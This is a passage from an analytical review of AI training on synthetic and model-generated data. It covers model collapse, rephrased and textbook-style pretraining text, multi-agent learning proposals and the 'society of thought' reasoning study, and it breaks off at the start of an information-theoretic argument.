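Most of the experiments used small models. OPT-125m, for example, has less than a five-hundredth of Chinchilla's parameter count. Shumailov and colleagues write that they could easily repeat their work with larger models trained from scratch, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions. It is also unclear whether larger models would degrade more or less. Xie and Hu cite work in which larger models were more prone to collapse, while Proskurina and colleagues say only that the largest models may behave differently.

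Collapse may also be less universal than Shumailov and colleagues claim. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) describes chains of simple networks that settle on a stable, structured dataset when they train on generated data. These networks are less like language models than OPT-125m is, but they are a counterexample to the claim that any such chain must degrade.

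Most studies also train each model on the output of its own predecessors. Training data from the web is more likely to include text from many different models, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have examined the long-term effects of training on such data.

The language-model chains involved little or no selection. The ninth-generation text about jackrabbits would have gone into the next training set along with everything else. In practice, people discard many poor answers before posting, and developers filter what they collect. A verifier that rejected wrong or meaningless text could interrupt the build-up of errors, but it couldn't restore rare content that the model no longer produces.

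Finally, the chains of models mostly replaced their data at each generation. The proofs by Shumailov and colleagues assume that each model trains only on the output of the one before it. (The published article's notation misstated this assumption, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed it in an *Author Correction*.) But new web pages don't erase old ones, people continue to write, and developers can keep the text they have already collected. In the group's experiment, keeping a tenth of the original data left only minor degradation. They recommend preserving access to the original data and to text that models did not write, and they expect developers who collected web text before language models became common to have an advantage.

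## The view that rewritten and selected machine text can extend the human corpus

In the collapse experiments, language models wrote with little guidance, and the next model trained on nearly everything they produced. But developers who use synthetic data in pretraining usually give a model human documents to work from, tell it what kind of text to write, discard some of the results and mix the rest with human text. People who hold this view argue that such text is already a normal part of pretraining and lets developers get more out of a limited supply of human text.

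A developer who runs short of human text can always train on the same text again. An experiment therefore supports this view only if it shows that models learn more from synthetic text than from another pass over the human text.

### How developers make the text

In the simplest method, rephrasing, a model receives a web page and an instruction to rewrite it in another style. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) used two styles in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. One prompt asks for a full article in Wikipedia-style English, and the other asks for a list of questions and answers that covers the whole document. One of their source pages is a shop's listing for a Porsche intercooler with twice the cooling area of the standard part. The article prompt produced three tidy paragraphs. The other prompt produced nine questions and answers, one of which nonsensically gives the standard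 part's cooling area as "100% more cooling area than the stock unit".

Rephrasing is not meant to add facts. It removes clutter and lets the model meet the same fact in different words.

A model can also write new material from a topic or an outline. Microsoft pioneered this approach with its phi models, which it trained partly on synthetic text written like textbooks. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of the later Phi-4 said such text improved reasoning, but acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts. In Kang and colleagues' own version, a model reads a web page and writes an outline for a ten-chapter textbook. It then writes each chapter, about 450 tokens long, from the outline alone. The prompts specify four audiences, from schoolchildren to experts.

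Some developers want a model to thoroughly learn a small set of documents, such as the manuals for one product. Rephrasing the documents may not provide enough variety. Kang and colleagues cite a study in which rephrased text soon stopped helping when researchers used it to train an existing model further. Instead of rephrasing, a model can list the people, places and ideas in a document and write a passage about how each pair is related. Twenty such entities make 190 pairs, so even a short document can yield a large amount of text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* that a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot infer "B is A". The new passages can compensate for this by stating the relation from the other side.

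Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Apple and Stanford propose a method that needs no prompts. They search the training text for pairs of related documents, such as a paper on a new type of neural network and a program that implements it. They train a model to predict one document in each pair from the other. They then give the model documents from the training text, and it writes a new related document for each. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) attributes the variety of the results partly to the variety of the starting documents and partly to the many documents that can relate to each one. For example, from a person's notes on coffeehouses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines and beans, and a promotional article comparing the city's coffee with New York's.

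### Rephrasing compared with repetition

In *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team (2025) at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, compared rephrasing text with repeating it. They trained an early version of K2 on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 23.76 per cent of the questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.39 per cent after ten passes over a single rephrased version, and 28.94 per cent after one pass over ten different rephrased versions.

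About 70 per cent of the total gain came from the single rephrased version, which the model read as often as it would have read the original. Varied wording therefore explains only part of the benefit. The rephrased text may also have been easier to learn from, or closer in form to the test questions. This is a single test of factual recall, and the team gives no margin of error, but it is the relevant comparison for a developer who is short of text.

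Models tend to lose information when they rewrite long documents, so the Kimi Team split each document into pieces, had a model rewrite them in order with the earlier pieces as context, and joined the results. The team then used an automatic check to compare the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source. It also rewrote mathematical documents as study notes and translated some from other languages into English.

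For K2's actual training, on 15.5 trillion tokens, its developers rephrased each collection at most twice, although ten versions had done best in the test. They describe synthetic data as a promising but unsettled way to keep scaling. The remaining problems they list are factual errors, unintended toxicity and the difficulty of working with very large datasets.

### A comparison of more than 1,000 models

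Kang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, made a much broader comparison, training over 1,000 models from scratch, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. In the main experiments, the training text was either web pages from Common Crawl, one kind of synthetic text, or a mixture of the two that was one-third or two-thirds synthetic. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, generated the synthetic text. The researchers measured loss on held-out human text from 15 sources, including books, court opinions, patents and film subtitles.

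Rephrased text on its own was no better than web text, but mixtures of the two were much better than either. Models trained on the larger amounts of data reached a given loss five to ten times faster with one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text than with web text alone. A mixture with two-thirds rephrased text did about as well.

To find the best share of synthetic text more precisely, the researchers trained about 400 more models, testing ten shares from none to all. For text rephrased as articles, the best share was consistently about 30 per cent. For text rephrased as questions and answers, it fell from about 50 per cent in the smaller runs to about 30 per cent in the larger ones.

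They also fitted the scaling law to the results for each mixture. Every mixture that included synthetic text had a lower estimated E than Common Crawl alone, which implies a lower loss even with unlimited text and a model of unlimited size. (E can differ between mixtures here because the test text comes from different sources than the training text.) This counts against the claim that any synthetic text must eventually hold a model back, although the estimates extrapolate very far from small models.

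The implications of the speed-up for a shortage of human text are harder to judge, because Kang and colleagues used Common Crawl without quality filtering as their baseline, whereas developers normally filter web pages before training on them. Filtering alone can bring large gains. In their survey of self-improvement, Yang and colleagues describe a filtered web collection, DCLM, with which a 7-billion-parameter model scored 64 per cent on MMLU using 40 per cent less computation than the previous best. The filter was a model, so models can also improve training text by selecting human writing, although this adds no new text. Rewriting a page in good English also removes poor writing, so some of the speed-up may come from cleaning that a filter could have done.

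Kang and colleagues also had enough web pages to train on each only once. Their experiments therefore show that a mixture can be better training material than raw web text, but not how far rephrasing can extend a fixed collection that a developer would otherwise train on repeatedly.

The benefit may also be smaller for the largest models. Mixtures with two-thirds rephrased text did marginally better than mixtures with one-third as the amount of training text grew, but marginally worse as the models grew. Kang and colleagues note that these trends still need checking in models with more than 100 billion parameters trained on more than 10 trillion tokens.

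### Why textbook-style text did worse

Models trained only on textbook-style text had notably higher loss than models trained on web text. When textbook-style text made up one-third of the mixture, models had lower loss than those trained on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but when it made up two-thirds, they remained worse. In the smaller runs, the best share of textbook-style text was often below 5 per cent. Kang and colleagues regard these results as largely consistent with theories of model collapse, but saw no sign of degradation from rephrased text.

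They did not test what caused the difference, but it may come from how the model wrote the two kinds of text. A rephrased page keeps many of the names, figures and odd details of its source, so rare content can survive even if the model would never have produced it unprompted. The model writes a textbook chapter from an outline alone and has to fill in the rest from what it already knows, so rare content is likely to disappear.

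Errors can also carry over from the outline to the chapters. One sample outline, for a book about the Baltimore Orioles baseball team's spring training, mistakenly lists the Gulf Coast League as one of the team's two main training fields. The model can't check this when it writes the chapter because it no longer has the web page.

Style may matter too, since court opinions and film subtitles are written very differently from textbooks. A smaller vocabulary does not seem enough to explain the results. Synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than Common Crawl, but Common Crawl did not give the lowest loss, even though it had the widest range and was closest to the test text.

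"Collapse" is a strong word for these results. Small amounts of the textbook text eventually helped, and the researchers' fits give even pure textbook text a lower E than Common Crawl. They also studied only one round of training on synthetic text, so their results provide little evidence about chains of models.

### A study of fine-tuning on unfiltered output

Another study from October 2025, *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* by Du, Wu and colleagues, seems to set a stricter limit. It reports that models remain stable with up to 20 per cent synthetic data and deteriorate from 30 per cent. The study used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

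However, they studied fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They first fine-tuned each model on human-written examples for tasks such as school mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. Each model then wrote new examples with answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it again on mixtures in which up to half the examples were its own. They deliberately did not filter or check the examples the models wrote.

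With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a synthetic share of 20 per cent lowered scores by at most 1.3 points. The mathematics score fell from 24.1 to 19.3 per cent at a share of 30 per cent, and to 14.2 at 50 per cent. The score in reading comprehension, where the answers are in the passage, fell less, from 68.2 to 65.1 and then to 60.3. At a share of 30 per cent, the smallest model lost 38 per cent of its original mathematics score and the largest lost 16 per cent.

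This doesn't contradict the finding that 30 per cent rephrased text is best for pretraining, because a model can rephrase a web page without having to solve anything. A model that solves only a quarter of mathematical problems, however, will probably write many wrong solutions, and without a check it trains on them.

The exact thresholds also deserve little weight. For the same model, task and synthetic share after one round, Du and colleagues report 19.3 per cent in one table and 23.8 in another. Their formula for a safe share gives about 16 per cent for the 12-billion-parameter model, but they give about 27 in the text. They also describe Shumailov and colleagues' work as a study of image generation, although it included the language-model experiment on Wikipedia text. Du and colleagues call themselves an independent research collaboration and name no institution.

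The finding that larger models tolerate more synthetic data is also uncertain. Kang and colleagues' pretraining results point slightly the other way, and both studies used models much smaller than those laboratories now train.

### What laboratories disclose

Some developers have moved beyond experimenting with synthetic text. Models wrote more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens Arcee AI used to train Trinity Large. That is nearly half, well above the share of about 30 per cent that Kang and colleagues found best for rephrased text in their larger runs. Kang and colleagues also cite Meta's account of Llama 4, which describes a separate stage of training on synthetic reasoning data between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

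*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the South Korean company SK Telecom trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens of web text, code, scientific material, books and synthetic data. The company substantially increased the share of programming data and of records in which a model uses tools. Late in pretraining, it also added instructions paired with answers, which developers traditionally save for post-training.

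These disclosures show that developers consider synthetic text worth using, but most don't show how much it helps. To measure that, outsiders would need results from the same training without the synthetic text, as in the Kimi Team's small test. Even then, it would matter which models wrote the text. SK Telecom reports that "stronger open-source models" wrote part of its new synthetic data, along with its own models.

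### The objection that this is distillation

If a stronger model writes the text, training on it is a form of distillation, and the weaker model may only be catching up with the stronger one. The developer of the strongest model has no better model to distill.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of most earlier work. They cite research in which text from a teacher model was up to seven times as effective as real data, but also research in which the student model's gains soon levelled off near the teacher's performance.

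The objection applies to much of the evidence so far. Mistral-7B-Instruct was larger than any model that Kang and colleagues trained on its text. The Kimi Team describes the rewriting without naming the model that did it, so the gain on SimpleQA could include knowledge which that model added.

Another experiment by Kang and colleagues slightly weakens the objection. They had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rephrase the same web pages, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on mixtures that included the rephrased text. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than the smallest model did. The largest model's text was no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's, and for articles it was consistently worse. If the trained models had benefited mainly from the rephrasing model's knowledge, the largest model's text should have been the most useful.

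But even the smallest writer had three times as many parameters as the learner, and Meta had trained it on far more text than the learner's 5 billion tokens. The experiment suggests that developers do not need the strongest available model to rephrase text, but it doesn't show that a model can write useful text for another model as capable as itself.

### Experiments in which the writer is no stronger than the learner

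Yang, Zhang and colleagues designed their experiments so that no stronger model wrote the synthetic text. They trained a 3-billion-parameter baseline model on 10 billion tokens of human text, repeated 20 times for a total of 200 billion tokens. They then trained the same model to write related documents, using only the original 10 billion tokens, and generated 75 billion tokens with it. Finally, they trained a new model of the same size from scratch on one pass through the synthetic text and 12.5 passes through the human text, again for a total of 200 billion tokens.

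A comparison model trained on 200 billion unique tokens of human text, which shows what a developer could achieve with 20 times as much. The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 billion tokens of human text, 125 billion synthetic tokens and 1 trillion training tokens in all. In this run the comparison model had only 482 billion unique tokens of human text, about ten times as much, because that was all that remained in the collection after they removed duplicates and long documents. The results below give average accuracy on six sets of questions and perplexity on held-out web text (lower perplexity is better).

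| Training tokens and measure | Repeated human text | With synthetic text | With more human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion, accuracy (per cent) | 47.66 | 49.98 | 53.20 |
| 200 billion, perplexity | 5.74 | 5.21 | 4.72 |
| 1 trillion, accuracy (per cent) | 55.35 | 56.19 | 57.08 |
| 1 trillion, perplexity | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.39 |

In both experiments, the synthetic text produced 40 to 50 per cent of the accuracy gain that more human text would have produced. It produced about half of the possible improvement in perplexity in the smaller experiment, but only about a sixth in the larger one. The accuracy gains in the larger experiment are also small enough to be partly noise. On two of the six sets of questions, the model with synthetic text did better than the one with more human text.

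The gains are surprising given how many mistakes the synthetic text contained. An automatic check found factual errors in 15.1 per cent of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7 per cent in the larger one, compared with 1.8 per cent of the human documents. Fewer than 1 per cent of the synthetic documents were near copies of their source documents. In the larger experiment, doubling the amount of synthetic text to 250 billion tokens worsened the results on every measure but one.

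How can a model learn anything new from a writer that has read only the same documents? Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated and so misses much of what they have in common. Suppose two documents, d₁ and d₂, express the same underlying idea c. To predict one from the other, the writer has to consider what the idea might be:

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) P(c | d₁), summed over the possible ideas c

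P(c | d₁) is the probability that the first document expresses a particular idea, and P(d₂ | c) is the probability of the second document given that idea. The writer learns to infer the idea and express it in a new way, and the next model can learn the connection from the writer's documents. On this account, the human text already contained the information, but the first model had failed to learn it. The researchers offer this as an interpretation, and the formula assumes that the two documents share only the idea.

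The comparison was somewhat unfair to repetition. It held the number of training tokens equal but did not count the computation needed to find the pairs, train the writer and produce the documents. It also relied on a separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to find the pairs. That model wrote none of the text, but using it to match related documents brought in some information from outside the collection.

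Even so, the experiments are good evidence that synthetic text can help without a stronger model to write it, at least for a model with 3 billion parameters. Du and colleagues also had models write for themselves and found that this did harm, but those models wrote answers to problems they often got wrong. In these experiments, every synthetic document began from a human one, and human text made up 62.5 per cent of the training tokens in the smaller experiment and 87.5 per cent in the larger. Yang, Zhang and colleagues ran only one round, so it is unknown whether the improved model could write even better documents for a successor.

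## The view that interacting AI systems can produce the knowledge that later models learn from

Rewriting and selecting text helps developers get more out of what people have written, but some researchers want AI systems to produce new knowledge by interacting. They argue that the human corpus came about in much the same way, since people wrote it over centuries while teaching, copying and debating one another.

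### Data that changes as the learners improve

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) that learning algorithms have become so good at absorbing data that the main obstacle is now producing new data. A fixed dataset, however large, limits a model to the relationships it contains. Their example is the double-slit experiment, which helped bring about quantum physics. An algorithm trained on everything people knew before the experiment could not have predicted the result.

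Reinforcement learning lets an agent produce its own data, because each action leads to new observations. But in a small, unchanging world, an agent soon settles into repeating the same actions and has nothing more to learn from. Researchers can reward it for curiosity, but computation used for exploring can't be used to improve what already works, and someone still has to decide which direction to explore.

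Agents that learn alongside one another keep meeting new challenges, because whenever one improves, the others face a different environment. Suppose a program that knows nothing about chess trains against a grandmaster. It loses every game, so it never receives a reward and learns nothing. If it plays a copy of itself instead, it wins about half the time, and its opponent improves as fast as it does. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compare this to cheetahs and their prey, each of which evolved to run faster because the other did. Researchers call the resulting series of challenges, which nobody designed, an autocurriculum.

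Autocurricula have produced some impressive game-playing programs. The developers of AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, chose its opponents from several pools, each of which forced it to learn particular strategies. AlphaStar came to rival champion players.

Competition for scarce resources can also make agents more varied, because agents do best when they find something the others overlooked. In one method, groups of agents grow or shrink according to their success. Crowding then pushes agents to give up mediocre habits they would otherwise have no reason to change.

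Agents can also learn by copying. For example, reinforcement learning agents readily learn to follow a more knowledgeable agent through a maze. People who copy a skill can improve it and pass it on, so each generation starts further ahead. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call this kind of progress, in which using one discovery creates the opportunity for the next, "compounding innovation". An agent then no longer has to choose between exploring and using what it knows.

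They also expect larger units to matter. In evolution, cells joined to form animals, and some insects formed colonies that act almost as single organisms. The larger unit shapes what its members experience, so it can reward them for specializing or move them all out of a bad equilibrium at once. An AI system could similarly set incentives for the agents within it. They note that intelligent members are more useful but harder to control than simple ones.

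This is a proposal about training, since the agents learn from the data that their interactions produce. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues admit that "contemporary multi-agent algorithms still fail at compounding innovation", and they explain why each mechanism tends to stop producing new behavior. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, skilled players end up with a small set of strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and their games no longer offer anything new. Copying takes less effort than inventing, so imitators can crowd out inventors, and an agent can copy only what another agent already does. They believe that human culture overcame these limits through a combination of competition, social relationships and larger-scale organization, but it is still a hypothesis that the same combination would work in AI systems.

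The double-slit example is also awkward for their case. A thousand algorithms debating the question could have predicted the result no better than one, because someone had to carry out the experiment. Interaction can create reliable new data by itself when it determines who is right, as in a game, but in physics that takes an experiment.

### A civilization of AI systems

Noam Brown of OpenAI argues for this view with a comparison to human history. He worked on the company's first reasoning models and on Cicero, a program that negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy and ranked in the top 10% of human players. He discussed multi-agent research in June 2025 in the Latent Space podcast interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*.

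Brown thinks people are wrong to describe human intelligence as a narrow band that AI will quickly pass through. Cavemen were anatomically identical to us, but they didn't build semiconductors or nuclear reactors, or go to the Moon. He attributes the difference to billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years. He said today's AI systems are "kind of like the cavemen of AI", and that billions of them interacting over a long period could answer questions far beyond what is possible now.

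The comparison is good evidence that a group can accomplish much more than its members' individual abilities would suggest. Its implications for language models are less clear. Unlike a caveman, a language model has trained on much of civilization's written record, so it already has some of the benefit of civilization. Human civilization also had constant contact with the physical world, where crops failed and bridges fell regardless of what people had agreed about them. Brown himself doubts that the self-play that made Go programs superhuman would work as well in subjects such as mathematics.

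Brown's remarks also do not make clear whether the models' weights would improve or only the documents and software the models consult. The second case would resemble human progress, since people today have a caveman's brain but grow up with schools and books.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue more broadly that intelligence has always been social, and they reject the idea of a single machine mind that improves itself to godlike ability. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organizing individuals. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups rather than with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let people build on knowledge they could not have worked out alone, and writing and law then preserved that knowledge in institutions. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain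 accounts without understanding the economy those accounts helped to run.

The essay mostly proposes ways to organize AI systems in use. An agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results, and a copy that got stuck could set up its own group. It also recommends that developers borrow from research on human teams, which has studied hierarchy, specialization and structured disagreement for a century, and build institutions in which agents fill defined roles, like judges and juries in a court. People would take part too. The essay doesn't give a method for training models on what these groups produce.

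### Diverse teams

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), two philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, draw on research on scientific communities to argue that a group of AI systems should do better than the best single system. They expect major discoveries to come from teams whose members approach problems differently. They complain that developers build, test and market AI models one at a time, and that the usual benchmarks rank individual models.

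Their first reason is that a diverse team searches more widely. They rely on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a diverse group can be expected to outperform a group of experts on a sufficiently hard problem. The experts tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places. In a diverse group, one member can often continue where another got stuck. The philosophers compare this with the discovery of DNA's structure, when James Watson and Francis Crick built on X-ray data from Rosalind Franklin.

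A diverse team is also slower to agree on the wrong answer. For much of the twentieth century, most researchers believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, partly because an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation and eventually showed it was right. A more uniform community might have dropped the idea.

Finally, a team can divide up aims that conflict within one mind, with some members following the evidence cautiously while others pursue unlikely ideas. Singer and Garzino Demo use this to answer critics who say that language models only look backwards, and that a model trained on the evidence available in the late nineteenth century would have concluded that powered flight was impossible. They reply that a team doesn't need every member to believe in an unlikely idea, as long as some of them keep working on it.

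Proponents of this view maintain that these arguments don't depend on a group's members being human, and that working in groups has fewer drawbacks for AI systems. But the arguments do depend on the members being different, and copies of one model with different instructions may share most of their blind spots. A team also has to recognize which of its ideas are good. In the ulcer and DNA cases, laboratory evidence showed which ideas were right, and diversity helped by ensuring that someone could find or use that evidence.

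These arguments concern how a team works on a problem, not how developers should train its members.

### Conditions for improvement without outside data

In the most extreme version of this view, a system keeps improving by training on its own language, with no new data from outside. Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind argues in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) that such a system could master any desired ability under three conditions. Its feedback must be informative enough and match what people want from the system, its experience must be broad enough, and it must have enough capacity and computing power.

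Schaul treats the third condition as the easiest to meet, since computing power keeps growing, and concentrates on the other two, feedback and coverage. Some of the experiments on synthetic data did not meet these conditions. Du and colleagues' models got poor feedback because they trained on wrong answers that nobody had checked. Coverage shrank in Shumailov and colleagues' chains, where each model passed on a narrower range of text than it had received.

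Schaul's solution is for models to play language games. Each game has rules for an exchange of text among one or more players and a way to score them at the end. Examples would be a debate with a judge or a negotiation over a price. The models get new data from the exchange and feedback from the score. Schaul recommends many narrow games over a single universal one, because a good score is much easier to devise for a narrow task.

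Schaul's paper is clearly a proposal for training, and the most explicit one about what could go wrong. The score has to keep matching what people want as the players get better at obtaining it, and a closed system has no outside source of correction if it stops matching. Schaul gives conditions under which improvement is possible in principle, but doesn't show that anyone can meet them for a subject such as medicine, where no simple score distinguishes a good answer from a merely plausible one.

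### Conversation within a single model

The most detailed experiments that supporters of this view cite are on models working alone. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They claim that these models reason better partly by simulating a conversation among different points of view, which they call a "society of thought".

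The researchers collected reasoning from six models on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were reasoning models. The other four were instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The researchers could compare each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one built from the same pretrained model: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct.

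Another model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in the reasoning: asking and answering questions, shifting to a different perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. The researchers compared how often each model showed a behaviour more than once on the same problem, adjusting for the length of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer questions, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile perspectives. QwQ-32B exceeded its relative by 46, 38 and 34 points on the same three behaviours, and was also 29 points more likely to show conflict.

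All four instruction-tuned models, ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, showed little of this behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 showed more of it on harder problems. In one chemistry problem, it questioned its own assumption about a starting material, writing "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." DeepSeek-V3 worked through the same problem without correcting itself, settled on "a reasonable estimate" and gave the wrong answer.

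Gemini also estimated how many voices each piece of reasoning contained, and each voice's personality and expertise. It found five voices in DeepSeek-R1's chemistry solution, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions, but only one in DeepSeek-V3's. The voices in the reasoning models differed more from one another in agreeableness and neuroticism than those in the instruction-tuned models, and less in conscientiousness. Kim and colleagues point out that research has found a roughly similar pattern in successful human teams.

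### Whether the voices are separate

One model produced all these voices, and another, Gemini, labelled them. The labels depend heavily on the researchers' instructions, which count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives and list words such as "but" and "wait", corrections, and moves between subproblems as possible signs of a new voice. Gemini might therefore find several voices in one person's check of a long calculation. Reasoning models check and correct themselves much more than instruction-tuned models do, so some of the difference between their results follows from these definitions.

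The researchers tested whether Gemini can tell speakers apart by giving it 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed and the text run together. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). It assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. But these debates really did have several speakers, so the test can't establish whether a model's reasoning has more than one.

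Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion. The distinction may not matter for their purposes, but it matters more for whether developers need many AI systems, because a model that can produce a useful internal debate has less need for other models. A group would have to contribute something the model couldn't supply by itself, such as knowledge from different training data.

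The researchers also estimated how much of the reasoning models' advantage comes from conversation. Using a statistical model, they put the total advantage at 26 percentage points of accuracy. They attributed 7 points to conversational behaviours and social roles, such as asking for opinions or disagreeing, and 1 more to the checking and similar habits that these encourage. A further 6 points were unexplained. By the researchers' own definition, these components should add up to 26, but they add up to only 14. In any case, the analysis is correlational, and whatever makes a model reason well could also make it write conversationally.

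### Steering one feature

To test for a causal effect, Kim and colleagues changed a model's internal activity while it was solving problems. They used an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts, they separated the activity in one layer into 32,768 features. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". About 66 per cent of its appearances in ordinary text were in conversation. As the model wrote each token, they added the feature to its activity:

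h′ = h + s·d

Here h is the model's normal activity in that layer, d is the direction that represents the feature, and s is the strength of the change. A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

The test was Countdown, an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 such problems, the model's accuracy rose from 27.1 per cent to 54.8 per cent at a strength of +10. The model also showed all four conversational behaviours more often, and it more often checked its results and went back to try another approach.

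Changing one feature doubled the accuracy, but the researchers picked that feature by hand. They considered only features that appear mainly in conversation and near the start of sentences, and chose this one because earlier research links surprise to changes of perspective. They also tested 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, on 16 problems each. The conversational features raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than the others. This comparison is better evidence about conversation in general, and it suggests that most of the 28-point gain is specific to the surprise feature.

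Suppressing the feature at a strength of −10 made all four conversational behaviours less common, but accuracy fell only to 23.8 per cent. One would expect a larger drop if the model had relied heavily on internal conversation to solve these problems.

The gain may also come partly from the model trying for longer. In one published example, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote a short paragraph and gave an answer that used numbers it had not been given (2.5, 1.5 and 3). With steering, it tried one combination after another, often starting with "Wait", until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). Trying more combinations makes it easier to solve a Countdown puzzle, whether or not the attempts resemble a conversation. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they counted behaviours, but not when they reported accuracy.

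Evans and colleagues nevertheless write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. In the discussion section of the study, which Evans and Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote, the claim is only that the social structure of reasoning "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning that it might be more than a side effect. The steering experiment tested one small distilled model on one game, so it supports only the weaker claim.

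### Training on conversations

The study's last experiments are the most relevant to this view because they changed the models' weights. Kim and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, to play Countdown. They rewarded correct answers and, to a small extent, correct formatting, but did not reward conversation. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent after 250 training steps.

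Conversational behaviour also became more common. The model asked and answered more questions, and perspectives conflicted more often. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, perhaps because the model needed fewer attempts to find an answer. Reconciliation hardly increased, so the supposed voices mostly competed instead of combining their ideas. At step 120 the model was writing phrases such as "Again, no luck", and Gemini identified two voices, one trying combinations and the other judging whether the problem could be solved. In the published example, eight attempts fail and the model suggests that the problem might be impossible.

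Next, they tested whether a model learns faster after training on conversations. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote dialogues in which two, three or four characters with different personalities solved Countdown problems together. The researchers kept 600 dialogues that reached correct answers and collected ordinary, single-voice solutions to the same 600 problems. They trained copies of Qwen-2.5-3B and of Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model of the same size, on either the dialogues or the single-voice solutions, then applied the same reinforcement learning. The table gives approximate accuracy at the steps for which they report both figures.

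| Model | Training step | Trained first on dialogues (per cent) | Trained first on single-voice solutions (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40 | 18 |

The early advantage is clear in both models, but the study gives conflicting accounts of whether it lasted. According to the main text, models trained on dialogues reached higher final accuracy. According to the graph's caption, the two kinds of model eventually converge. Another caption states that the Qwen model without any preparatory training eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, which would put both near 58 per cent. If the captions are right, the dialogues saved training time but did not raise the accuracy that the models could reach.

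It's also uncertain whether the use of several voices helped the models. In the printed examples, the characters in the dialogue make a false start and one says "Wait, let me recalculate", while the single-voice solution goes straight to the answer and checks it. Examples of recovering from a mistake may be useful whoever makes the correction. A fairer comparison would use single-voice solutions with similar false starts.

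One model wrote every part in the dialogues, so no separate models exchanged ideas in these runs. Because that model was ten times the size of the learners, the preparatory training was a form of distillation. This doesn't bias the comparison if the same model also wrote the single-voice solutions, but the experiments don't show whether several models can teach one another. Experiments that train several models together address that more directly.

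Kim and colleagues also took models trained on Countdown dialogues and used reinforcement learning to teach them a different task, judging 23,299 political claims that the website PolitiFact had checked. These models improved faster at first than models with no preparatory training. However, the researchers did not compare them with models trained on single-voice solutions, so any practice at step-by-step reasoning might have given the same head start. The abstract of the conference version of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, listed for ICML 2026, likewise claims faster improvement only over base models. It no longer mentions the comparison with single-voice training.

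## The view that improvement needs information from outside the models

People who hold this view argue that neither more machine-written text nor more conversation between models can replace information from outside the models. A model playing Countdown can check its own answer by doing the arithmetic, but it can't find out whether a new drug works by discussing it with copies of itself.

### The information argument

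The formal version of this view uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It states that processing data cannot add information about whatever the data came from. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to language models. Let X be the facts that determine which answers are right, D the training text and Z the trained model. If training uses nothing but D and random numbers, then

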